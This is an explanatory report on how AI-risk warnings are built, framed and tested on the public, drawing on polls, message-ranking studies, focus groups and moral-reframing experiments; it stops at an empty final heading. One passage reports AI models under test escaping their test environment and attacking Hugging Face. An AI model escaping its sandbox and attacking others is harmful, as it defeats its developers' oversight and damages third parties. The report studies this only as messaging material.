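# Public Messaging about AI Risk: Slogans, Moral Frames and Caveats

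## What a public message about AI risk is made of

A risk message is a public statement that something may cause harm. It usually includes a cause, a likelihood and a demand that the audience support something to prevent the harm. Risk messages about artificial intelligence cover harms from fraud and lost jobs to existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Scientists, campaign groups, company heads and clergy have issued these messages, most of them since 2023, in open letters, books, interviews and sermons.

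Here is an invented example:

> AI that improves itself will probably escape human control by 2035 and kill millions of people. Until someone can show how to control it, governments should forbid companies to build it.

Those two sentences have six parts, and a reader can get each of them wrong separately.

| Part | In the example | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | millions of people die | everyone dies |
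| Cause | AI that improves itself escapes control | any AI, including the chatbot on a phone |
| Likelihood | "probably" | certainly |
| Date | by 2035 | in 2035, or any day now |
| Condition | until someone can show how to control it | forever |
| Demand | governments forbid companies to build it | somebody has to stop these people |

Real warnings rarely contain all six parts. The 2023 extinction statement gives no likelihood or date, and the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a harm and a condition but no demand. A likelihood is almost meaningless without a date, since a 10% chance of disaster this decade calls for a very different response from a 10% chance over the next thousand years. A condition can apply to the harm ("if companies build it") or to the demand ("until someone can show how to control it"), and a reader who moves it from one to the other changes the message.

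### Frames, slogans and guardrail language

A frame is the choice of which aspect of an issue to emphasise, and it affects how people judge the issue. A campaigner could argue for the ban in the example as protection for workers or as a matter of national security without changing the ban. A moral frame presents the issue as a matter of right and wrong, for example as recklessness, injustice or an offence against human dignity.

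Audiences do not always see AI in moral terms without prompting. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Only 24% agreed at least somewhat that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, but 59% agreed that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that people should not cross. This apparent inconsistency may arise because many people have moral reactions to AI that they would not describe as moral, or it may be largely due to how the two items were worded.

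A slogan is a phrase short enough for people to repeat from memory and use without its original context. The example could be shortened to the slogan "AI will kill millions by 2035", but that would drop the "probably", the "until" and the whole demand. The takeaway is what a person believes the message said, measured after they read or hear it.

Guardrail language means the words that limit what a message claims or permits. It is unrelated to "guardrails" in the policy sense of safety rules for AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 91% of 1,202 adults in a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll considered AI guardrails important. They were endorsing rules for the technology, not careful wording in warnings about it.

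Guardrail language comes in three kinds, and deleting each one does a different kind of damage:

- A caveat states uncertainty or limited scope: "Researchers disagree about how likely this is." Without it the claim sounds stronger.
- A condition is a clause about when a claim or demand applies: "until someone can show how to control it." Without it a temporary ban becomes a permanent one.
- A disclaimer states what the speaker does not mean or does not endorse: "Nobody should threaten people who work on AI." Without it the claim and the demand stay exactly as they were, but a listener has more room to guess at what else the speaker would approve of.

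### How other people enlarge or shrink a warning

Most people hear a warning second-hand. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson et al., 1988) gives the standard account of how warnings change as they are passed on. An accident or a report sends out a signal about a danger. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, government agencies and friends act as "stations" that select part of the signal, interpret it, attach values to it and pass it on, amplifying or weakening it. The public reacts to the version it receives, with protests, lawsuits, boycotts or calls for regulation. Those reactions can spread from one company to a whole industry, and news coverage of them starts the process again. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly but hurt the nuclear industry for decades, while radon gas in homes, which causes lung cancer, has alarmed relatively few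 people.

An old complaint about this framework is that talk of amplifying a signal assumes someone knows the signal's correct strength. Epidemiologists can supply that for radon, but nobody can for extinction from AI, because experts' estimates differ widely. The framework is therefore useful for tracing how reporters and institutions changed a warning, but much less useful for judging whether the public is too frightened or not frightened enough.

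### The main messages, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google and begins to warn the public about AI.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, releases its one-sentence statement on extinction.
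- November 2023: Governments including those of the United States and China sign the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions possible catastrophic harm.
- June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind demand a "right to warn" about dangers inside their companies.
- April 2025: The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes *AI 2027*, a dated scenario in which one of two endings is human extinction.
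- May 2025: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute releases a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it.
- January 2026: Amodei sets out the dangers of powerful AI at length in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.
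- 2026: Pope Leo XIV takes up AI in an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching.

Nonprofits run most of the organised campaigns. They include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, the protest group PauseAI, and ControlAI, which lobbies legislators. Some heads of AI companies, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the extinction statement while building the technology it concerns, and critics have accused them of using such warnings to advertise its power.

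Opponents object to these messages for different reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in an October 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and his firm later helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the same methods as Hinton, thinks the extinction claims are wrong. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors supported regulation but criticized the pause letter. They wanted regulation to address harms that companies were already causing, and held that talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from those harms. Of the six parts of a message, Andreessen rejects the demand, LeCun the likelihood, and Gebru and Bender the choice of harm.

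### Much concern, little priority

These messages reach a public that is already uneasy. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of 3,488 US adults were more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", up from 37% in 2021. Another 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

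The concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% through three more years of warnings. Nearly all of the increase came in the year when ChatGPT reached the public and the first open letters appeared, so Pew's series cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warnings. Although the total has been stable, age groups moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The question also doesn't distinguish between kinds of concern, so someone who dislikes chatbots in schools and someone who expects extinction will give the same answer.

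People in both parties also express worry when asked more pointed questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults held that view in late September 2026, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 42% of 1,330 citizens surveyed expected AI to affect the country badly over ten years, while 17% expected it to do good. In the same survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

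Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October 2026, reported by EconoTimes, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. Other polls before the November midterm elections found similar top issues. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) put the economy first, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, health care and Iran as the leading issues.

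Even the 35% is a generous figure, because respondents could name several issues. Polls that allow only one answer leave far less room for AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. PBS News put the sample at about 80,000 voters. Gallup (2026) sets an even harder test. It asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list, so AI counts only if respondents think of it themselves.

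People this worried about AI still rank it low partly because a question about AI alone lets them express concern without giving anything up, while a ranking makes them weigh AI against problems like the grocery bill. Distance in time also matters. Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but over the next twenty years. And many people think AI is riskier for others than for themselves. When Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI would be, 49% chose one of the top two steps on a five-step scale for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves.

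AI may also have low salience in election polls partly because the candidates have not offered a contrast on it. Voters can hardly use an issue to choose between parties if they see no difference between them on it. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked half of their October sample, roughly 1,270 adults, which party they trusted more on AI, and 49% answered neither, the highest figure among 13 issues. Labow found 39% trusting neither party two weeks earlier, with different wording. AI's salience could change quickly if one party offered a contrast.

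Concern about AI seems to become a priority more easily when its source is nearby. "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address," Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University told EconoTimes. Quinnipiac found 72% against an AI data center in their community, and in an October Gallup poll of registered voters, 30% rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote. Data-center construction is a narrower subject than AI, and rating it extremely important is a stricter test than naming it among several issues. The 72% figure needs care, though, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center had found only 49% opposed to new data centers in their area, with the same 21% in support as in Quinnipiac's poll. Opinion may have hardened between March and September, but Annenberg also recorded 30% as neutral, and a question without an easy middle option will push many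 people to one side.

### Two measures of a message

Polls like these describe the audience. Judging a particular message requires knowing whether people understood it correctly and whether it moved them.

To measure accuracy, a researcher compares what people took from the message with the original, part by part: which harm, from what cause, how likely, by when, on what condition, and what the speaker wanted done. Persuasion is the change in belief, concern, priority or behaviour among people who saw the message, compared with similar people who did not. These changes need to be measured separately, because a message can frighten someone who then does nothing. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about AI, what they feel about it and what they do, and warn that none of these translates directly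 into the others.

The two measures can give different results. One reader of the invented warning might recall all six parts and be unmoved. Another might come away sure that all AI will kill everyone in 2035 and sign a petition that evening. A campaign that counts signatures would consider the second reader a success, while one that tests only comprehension would consider the first a success. Neither result shows whether the warning is true, since people can understand a false warning and act on it.

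## Choosing which harm to lead with

A campaign may worry about five harms from AI, but a headline or a thirty-second video has room for one. It can lead with extinction, misuse (people using AI to make weapons, break into computers or run scams), job losses, harm to children, or another harm that is already happening, such as biased decisions or misinformation. The choice affects how many people listen and which demands sound sensible to them. Someone who fears losing a job will ask the government for different things than someone who fears extinction.

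### What speaks for each harm

Extinction is the largest harm a campaign can lead with, and it is the main reason groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute campaign. Many people take the idea seriously. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a polling firm that works for Democrats, 69% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful to people. But neither figure shows that warnings about extinction would get these people to act.

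Misuse is the harm that experts name most often, but only by a narrow margin. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who each chose the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. These shares are too low for a campaign to claim that experts agree on which harm matters most. Misuse does have the practical advantage that the villain is a person, so the audience doesn't need to accept any claim about machines pursuing their own goals.

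Worry about jobs is widespread. In a Blue Rose Research survey of 6,594 people in March 2026, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and 56% were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job to AI within a year. The second figure should not be taken at face value, because only 52% in the same survey were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason, which would include AI. Some of the worry seems to come from the mention of AI in the question.

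People worry about AI's effect on children and relationships about as much as its effect on jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. In that survey, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their children might form a romantic relationship with an AI. The survey took place before the August 2025 news coverage of a lawsuit over the suicide of a California teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

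### The ranking test of October 2025

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of these harms as campaign themes. They work for the Seismic Foundation (a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk), Blue State (a campaign agency) and the Centre for Future Generations (a Brussels think tank). On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States. The themes were children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to do something like sign a petition.

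Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children scored about equally, which suggests that the theme's appeal doesn't depend much on wording. By contrast, much of mental health's low average came from a single message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked the theme as best and worst about equally often. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can greatly lower a theme's score.

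The order varied somewhat between groups. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality. Trump voters were among the most receptive to messages about weapons. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which overstates the results.

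A ranking also can't show that any of the messages changed anyone's mind. It only compares the 18 messages with one another, so all of them may persuade people, or none may. Participants reported what they thought would move them, and nobody measured their beliefs before and after. The jobs result looks like an especially doubtful guide to whether people will act, because people in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

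One experiment did measure change, and its results should worry anyone planning to lead with jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes how the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people modestly more worried about unemployment but left their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income essentially unchanged. Menon and Zhang tested forecasts rather than campaign messages, and a message with a villain and a demand might do better. Still, a theme can rank first and have little effect on what people want the government to do.

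The ranking also depends on which themes were tested. *What concerns people about AI*, an online discussion of a survey by the group Clearer Thinking, lists misinformation, scams, authoritarian control, lost jobs and concentrated power as the most widely shared concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues tested jobs but had no theme for misinformation, scams or authoritarian control. They also had a strategy to argue for. The ranking may have changed since they collected their data, which was before the AI incidents and the midterm campaign of 2026.

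### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, inferred from research on other subjects. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

One possible explanation for the weaker results of extinction messages is fear of death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their mortality defend the beliefs they already hold and push the reminder away. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve mass death, did better than messages about extinction. Messages about children came second, even though focus-group participants who talked about children kept returning to teenagers' suicides. In 2022 a large replication project, Many Labs 4, also failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments. And when Rethink Priorities looked at why people rejected the extinction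 statement, the most common reason, mentioned by 36% of them, was that other priorities were more important, climate change in particular. People may not notice or admit that they are avoiding thoughts of death, but someone who would rather talk about climate change is not avoiding catastrophe in general.

The next candidate explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. It would make a scenario in which AI improves itself within a few years feel unreal. Menon and Zhang's experiment fits this loosely. The 2060 forecast was the only one that significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because it seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. But distrust of forecasters would produce the same pattern. Extinction messages also don't have to mention a date or a growth curve, so this bias can explain why people reject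 some of them, but not why they reject the theme of extinction.

The self-reference effect explains the ranking better. People remember information more easily when they can relate it to their own lives, as most people can with jobs and children. The effect fits less well lower down the ranking, where mental health scored worse than weapons of mass destruction despite being at least as personal. Even people without children ranked the children theme second. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved public opinion. They reply that millions of people then alive had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is plausible, but if such an indirect memory counts as self-reference, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

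A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), participants rated existential risks well below immediate ones on whether AI could cause them and on how likely they were within ten years. They rated the two about equal on how significant the impact would be if they did occur, which is strange if they had human extinction fully in mind. If disbelief is the main obstacle, evidence that AI can escape control should help more than leading with a different harm.

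### An incident in place of a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two focus-group studies, with sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women held on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to record what they think of each passage.

The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The problem was more likely the executives as messengers than a lower level of general worry about AI among conservatives. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw AI as at least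 somewhat risky for society.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story in the August script. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Participants in July had treated catastrophic risk as conjecture, but now it seemed plausible to them. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizable.

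It is hard to say how much of that effect came from the incident, because Engagious changed other things between the rounds and no group heard the new script without the incident. The August script openly admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. In addition, these were focus groups, where a few talkative people can influence the rest, and the summary gives no scores or participant numbers. The result is a good reason to run a randomised test of real incidents against expert warnings, but it is weaker support for a general rule.

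A campaign that uses the incident should also be careful about what it says the incident proves. Booth reports that many people called it a "warning shot", but that its immediate consequences were limited and missing details made its severity hard to judge. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, took it as a wake-up call about losing control of more powerful models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute stressed that the test environment was never properly sealed. Neither reading is enough to show a risk of extinction, which requires a further argument about what more capable systems would do. Listeners may fill that gap themselves, as Engagious' participants did with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

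Engagious advises putting the harms in order instead of choosing one. The script should begin with present problems (jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy) and then cover the Hugging Face incident. It should then turn to future catastrophes, with people misusing AI before AI acting by itself, and end with the demands. These are six fairly moderate policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that wants only these policies may therefore not need to convince anyone about extinction. The finding is less useful to a campaign for a ban on superintelligence, since a ban was not among the six.

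### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

If Gebru and Bender's objection to the pause letter is right, campaigns should avoid leading with extinction even if doing so is effective. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public debate about risk, responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that also called for attention to present harms and described existential-risk narratives as "fearmongering".

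Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on individuals in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

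As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

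| Belief about immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Their impact would be significant (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the −0.42 change looks like distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found a slightly positive change instead. Most of the other changes are too small to distinguish from zero, but none is negative. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the study to argue that concern about one AI risk generally adds to concern about others. The same post quotes Emma Hoes dismissing extinction scenarios as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so she is unlikely to have been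 hoping to find that they don't distract from other concerns.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of harm highly without giving anything up, but a legislature has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the study leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible. Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

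### What a longer warning changes

Five headlines are not much to read, and other researchers have given people more to read or hear, questioning them before and after. This measures how people's answers change but leaves the cause of the change less certain.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little immediate effect. The study also included a "Doomsday" group to check that reading could shift opinions at all. The group's 100 members read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, and only the 97 who passed a reading test had their answers counted.

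These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for this change, meaning the data are about 147,000 times more probable if opinions changed than if they did not. The readers also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37, but this result is less reliable than it looks because the questions about testing were different before and after, and everyone got them in the same order. Views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is close to the centre of most extinction arguments. The articles clearly made readers more negative about AI, but there is no clear sign that readers accepted the specific claim.

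An event at Harvard raised attendees' average estimate of existential risk from AI, though the audience was very unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people at a talk by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys in a way that allowed their answers to be matched. The 89 estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 leaving them unchanged.

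Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to show that experts resist the argument, but the pattern suggests that a talk like this has more effect on people who are new to the argument than on people who already know it.

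The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares' arguments from the effect of spending an hour among people who take them seriously, or of answering the same question twice. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have affected the answers even though they were anonymous. One of them also gave the talk. The audience had chosen to attend, and its average estimate before the talk was already 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. A pilot by Wilson, who argues for a mass movement on AI safety, had an even weaker design. After about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned, but people are poor judges of how much their own attitudes have just changed.

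None of this contradicts the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues. Extinction can be the least attractive of 18 short messages and still change the minds of people who spend an hour on it. It may therefore work better as the subject of a lecture than as the opening of a video.

### May a campaign lead with a lesser fear?

Suppose a campaign's staff fear extinction most, but messages about jobs do better in their tests. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares argues that they should talk about extinction anyway. He thinks hiding one's real view is dishonest and that audiences notice, because arguments about an issue the speaker considers secondary tend to come out slightly wrong. He also thinks hiding it is unnecessary, and recalls a dinner where guests worried about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that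 he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out and might exist within three years. Soares adds that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop superintelligence, and that there may not be time to spend many years leading the public from familiar problems to that one.

The dinner is weak evidence about the public, since officials who accept such invitations are probably more interested than most voters, and Soares does not claim expertise in politics. His point about remedies is much stronger, and Blue Rose Research's slides illustrate it with a sample advertisement that leads with job losses. The advertisement calls for a guaranteed new job, guaranteed health care and protection from losing one's home, at the expense of corporations and billionaires. A government could grant all of this without slowing the development of superintelligence.

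Claims about familiar harms can also be inaccurate. The same advertisement opens by claiming that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes strict regulation of technology, objects that this figure has no credible basis and is far from the estimates in mainstream economic research. A campaign that drops extinction because it sounds exaggerated is no more honest if it then exaggerates job losses.

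One argument for starting from shared concerns is that an early success can lead to broader action. Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI to the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one political cause. They argue that public anger over chatbots and teenagers' suicides could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against catastrophic risks. They concede that it could just as well end with age limits and content warnings. A simpler argument is that it is not a lie to begin with the worries a listener already shares, since a person who fears extinction may sincerely believe that AI threatens jobs and children too.

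The two sides are closer than they appear, because Soares objects to hiding the larger fear and Engagious' script doesn't hide it. The script starts with jobs and gets to AI as a threat to humanity within one sitting. The approach Soares describes as too slow spreads the same sequence over years, so that people hear about jobs now and about extinction once they seem ready. Such a campaign could also backfire, because someone who signed a petition to protect jobs could reasonably feel used on learning that the organisers had wanted the signature for another purpose. Trippenbach and colleagues have published their version of the strategy, so any opponent can quote it.

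A campaign could avoid most of this with one sentence, such as "What we fear most is losing control of AI altogether, but you don't have to agree with us about that to want these rules." None of these tests measured how much support a campaign would lose by saying this.

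## Choosing a moral frame

After choosing a harm, a campaign can present it as a danger or as a wrong. "AI could kill millions of people" describes a danger without blaming anyone, as an earthquake warning would. "Companies are risking millions of lives without asking anyone" adds a wrongdoer (the companies), people they have wronged (everyone they failed to ask) and a duty they are breaking (to get consent first).

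Each addition is a further claim, which can be false even if the danger is real. Calling a company reckless, for example, implies that its managers know about the risk and accept it anyway. The additions also affect which demands sound sensible. If a message identifies a wrongdoer, people may want punishment or legal liability, which would make no sense for a natural hazard such as an earthquake.

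### Frames in use

Campaigners have presented AI as a wrong in at least six ways, which appeal to different values:

- Gambling with lives appeals to care for others and to consent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared AI companies to people playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth.
- Injustice appeals to fairness. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, suggests the line "Technology should help create a fairer society—not deepen existing inequities."
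- Dehumanisation appeals to human dignity, as in the August script that Engagious tested.
- Hubris appeals to humility. The 2023 pause letter described a race to build minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".
- Theft appeals to ownership and fair reward. In January 2026, musicians, actors and writers ran a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation".
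- Duty to children appeals to the protection of the weak. In August 2025, 44 US attorneys general warned AI companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

Religious speakers have their own versions of some of these, such as idolatry and the Tower of Babel.

Different moral frames suit different demands. A company could answer the charge of theft by paying authors and then carry on building superintelligence. It could answer the charge of gambling by showing that its system is safe, so that frame suits a conditional demand, such as a ban "until someone can show how to control it". But proof of safety wouldn't answer the charge of dehumanisation, because an AI that never harms anyone could still take over work or friendships that people think should be human. A campaign that uses this frame to ask for a temporary ban may confuse its audience about what would end the ban.

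### Arguing from the audience's values

Moral foundations theory is one explanation of why a frame appeals to some people more than others. It traces moral judgements to five kinds of intuition: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which includes disgust and the avoidance of contamination. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) summarises the research as finding that everyone values all five to some degree. US liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness and less on the other three, but this doesn't mean that conservatives care little about harm.

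Most of the frames in the list appeal to care or fairness. Dehumanisation and hubris come closest to purity, since both suggest that AI crosses a boundary it should not. The Americans who told Eom and colleagues that AI will cross such boundaries may have meant something like this. None of the six appeals mainly to loyalty, although arguments about national security do.

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from the audience's values instead of one's own. The researchers Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it on entrenched political issues (Stanford News, 2015). In one experiment, they randomly assigned 261 people from a university's alumni pool to read one of three short articles. One defended same-sex marriage as equal treatment, another defended it by describing same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans, and the third was about the history of skiing. Participants then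 rated their agreement with six statements about same-sex marriage on a five-point scale.

Conservatives who read the patriotic article supported same-sex marriage by 0.58 points more than those who read about equality, and 0.52 points more than those who read about skiing. The skiing comparison matters more because it shows that the patriotic article worked better than no message about marriage. But that estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.02, so the true effect could be almost nothing or a full point. "Conservative" here meant about 5 on a seven-point scale where 4 was moderate, so we can infer little from this result about the far right.

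People rarely appeal to their opponents' values unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked participants to write arguments to persuade their political opponents, fewer than 10% did so. People will often use such an argument if someone else writes it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 US liberals to choose an environmental message for a conservative audience, and 73% chose the one written in conservative terms, mainly because they expected it to work. The rest wanted to stay true to their own values. Whichever message they chose, participants in general felt more comfortable with the liberal one. Their discomfort resembles Soares' objection to leading with a lesser fear, since a speaker who calls AI a contamination but thinks purity is a silly basis for policy is hiding that opinion from the audience.

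Later results are mixed. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla cite a field experiment in which conversations about abortion, adapted to each person's stated values, shifted attitudes. They also list several studies that found no benefit or only a partial one. One of these, according to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, compared liberal and conservative moral arguments for wearing a face mask with a plain request to wear one. In 2026 Voit, Twardawski and Fischer repeated a 2016 test of patriotic arguments for protecting the environment. According to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, appeals to conservative values did not close the gap between liberals and conservatives in either of their two studies. Feinberg and Willer have suggested that some failures come from badly constructed messages. That may be right, but it makes the theory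 hard to test unless researchers can say beforehand which messages are well constructed. The same uncertainty affects the broader practice of matching messages to people's goals, needs and values. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) reviewed 702 experiments on this practice and wrote that there is "little understanding of how and when to use it".

None of these experiments was about AI, and the method may not transfer easily. Reframing is meant for people whose politics lead them to oppose a policy, but Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to see AI as risky. Reframing will be more useful if opposition to regulation becomes part of one party's identity.

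### What FrameWorks found about AI bias

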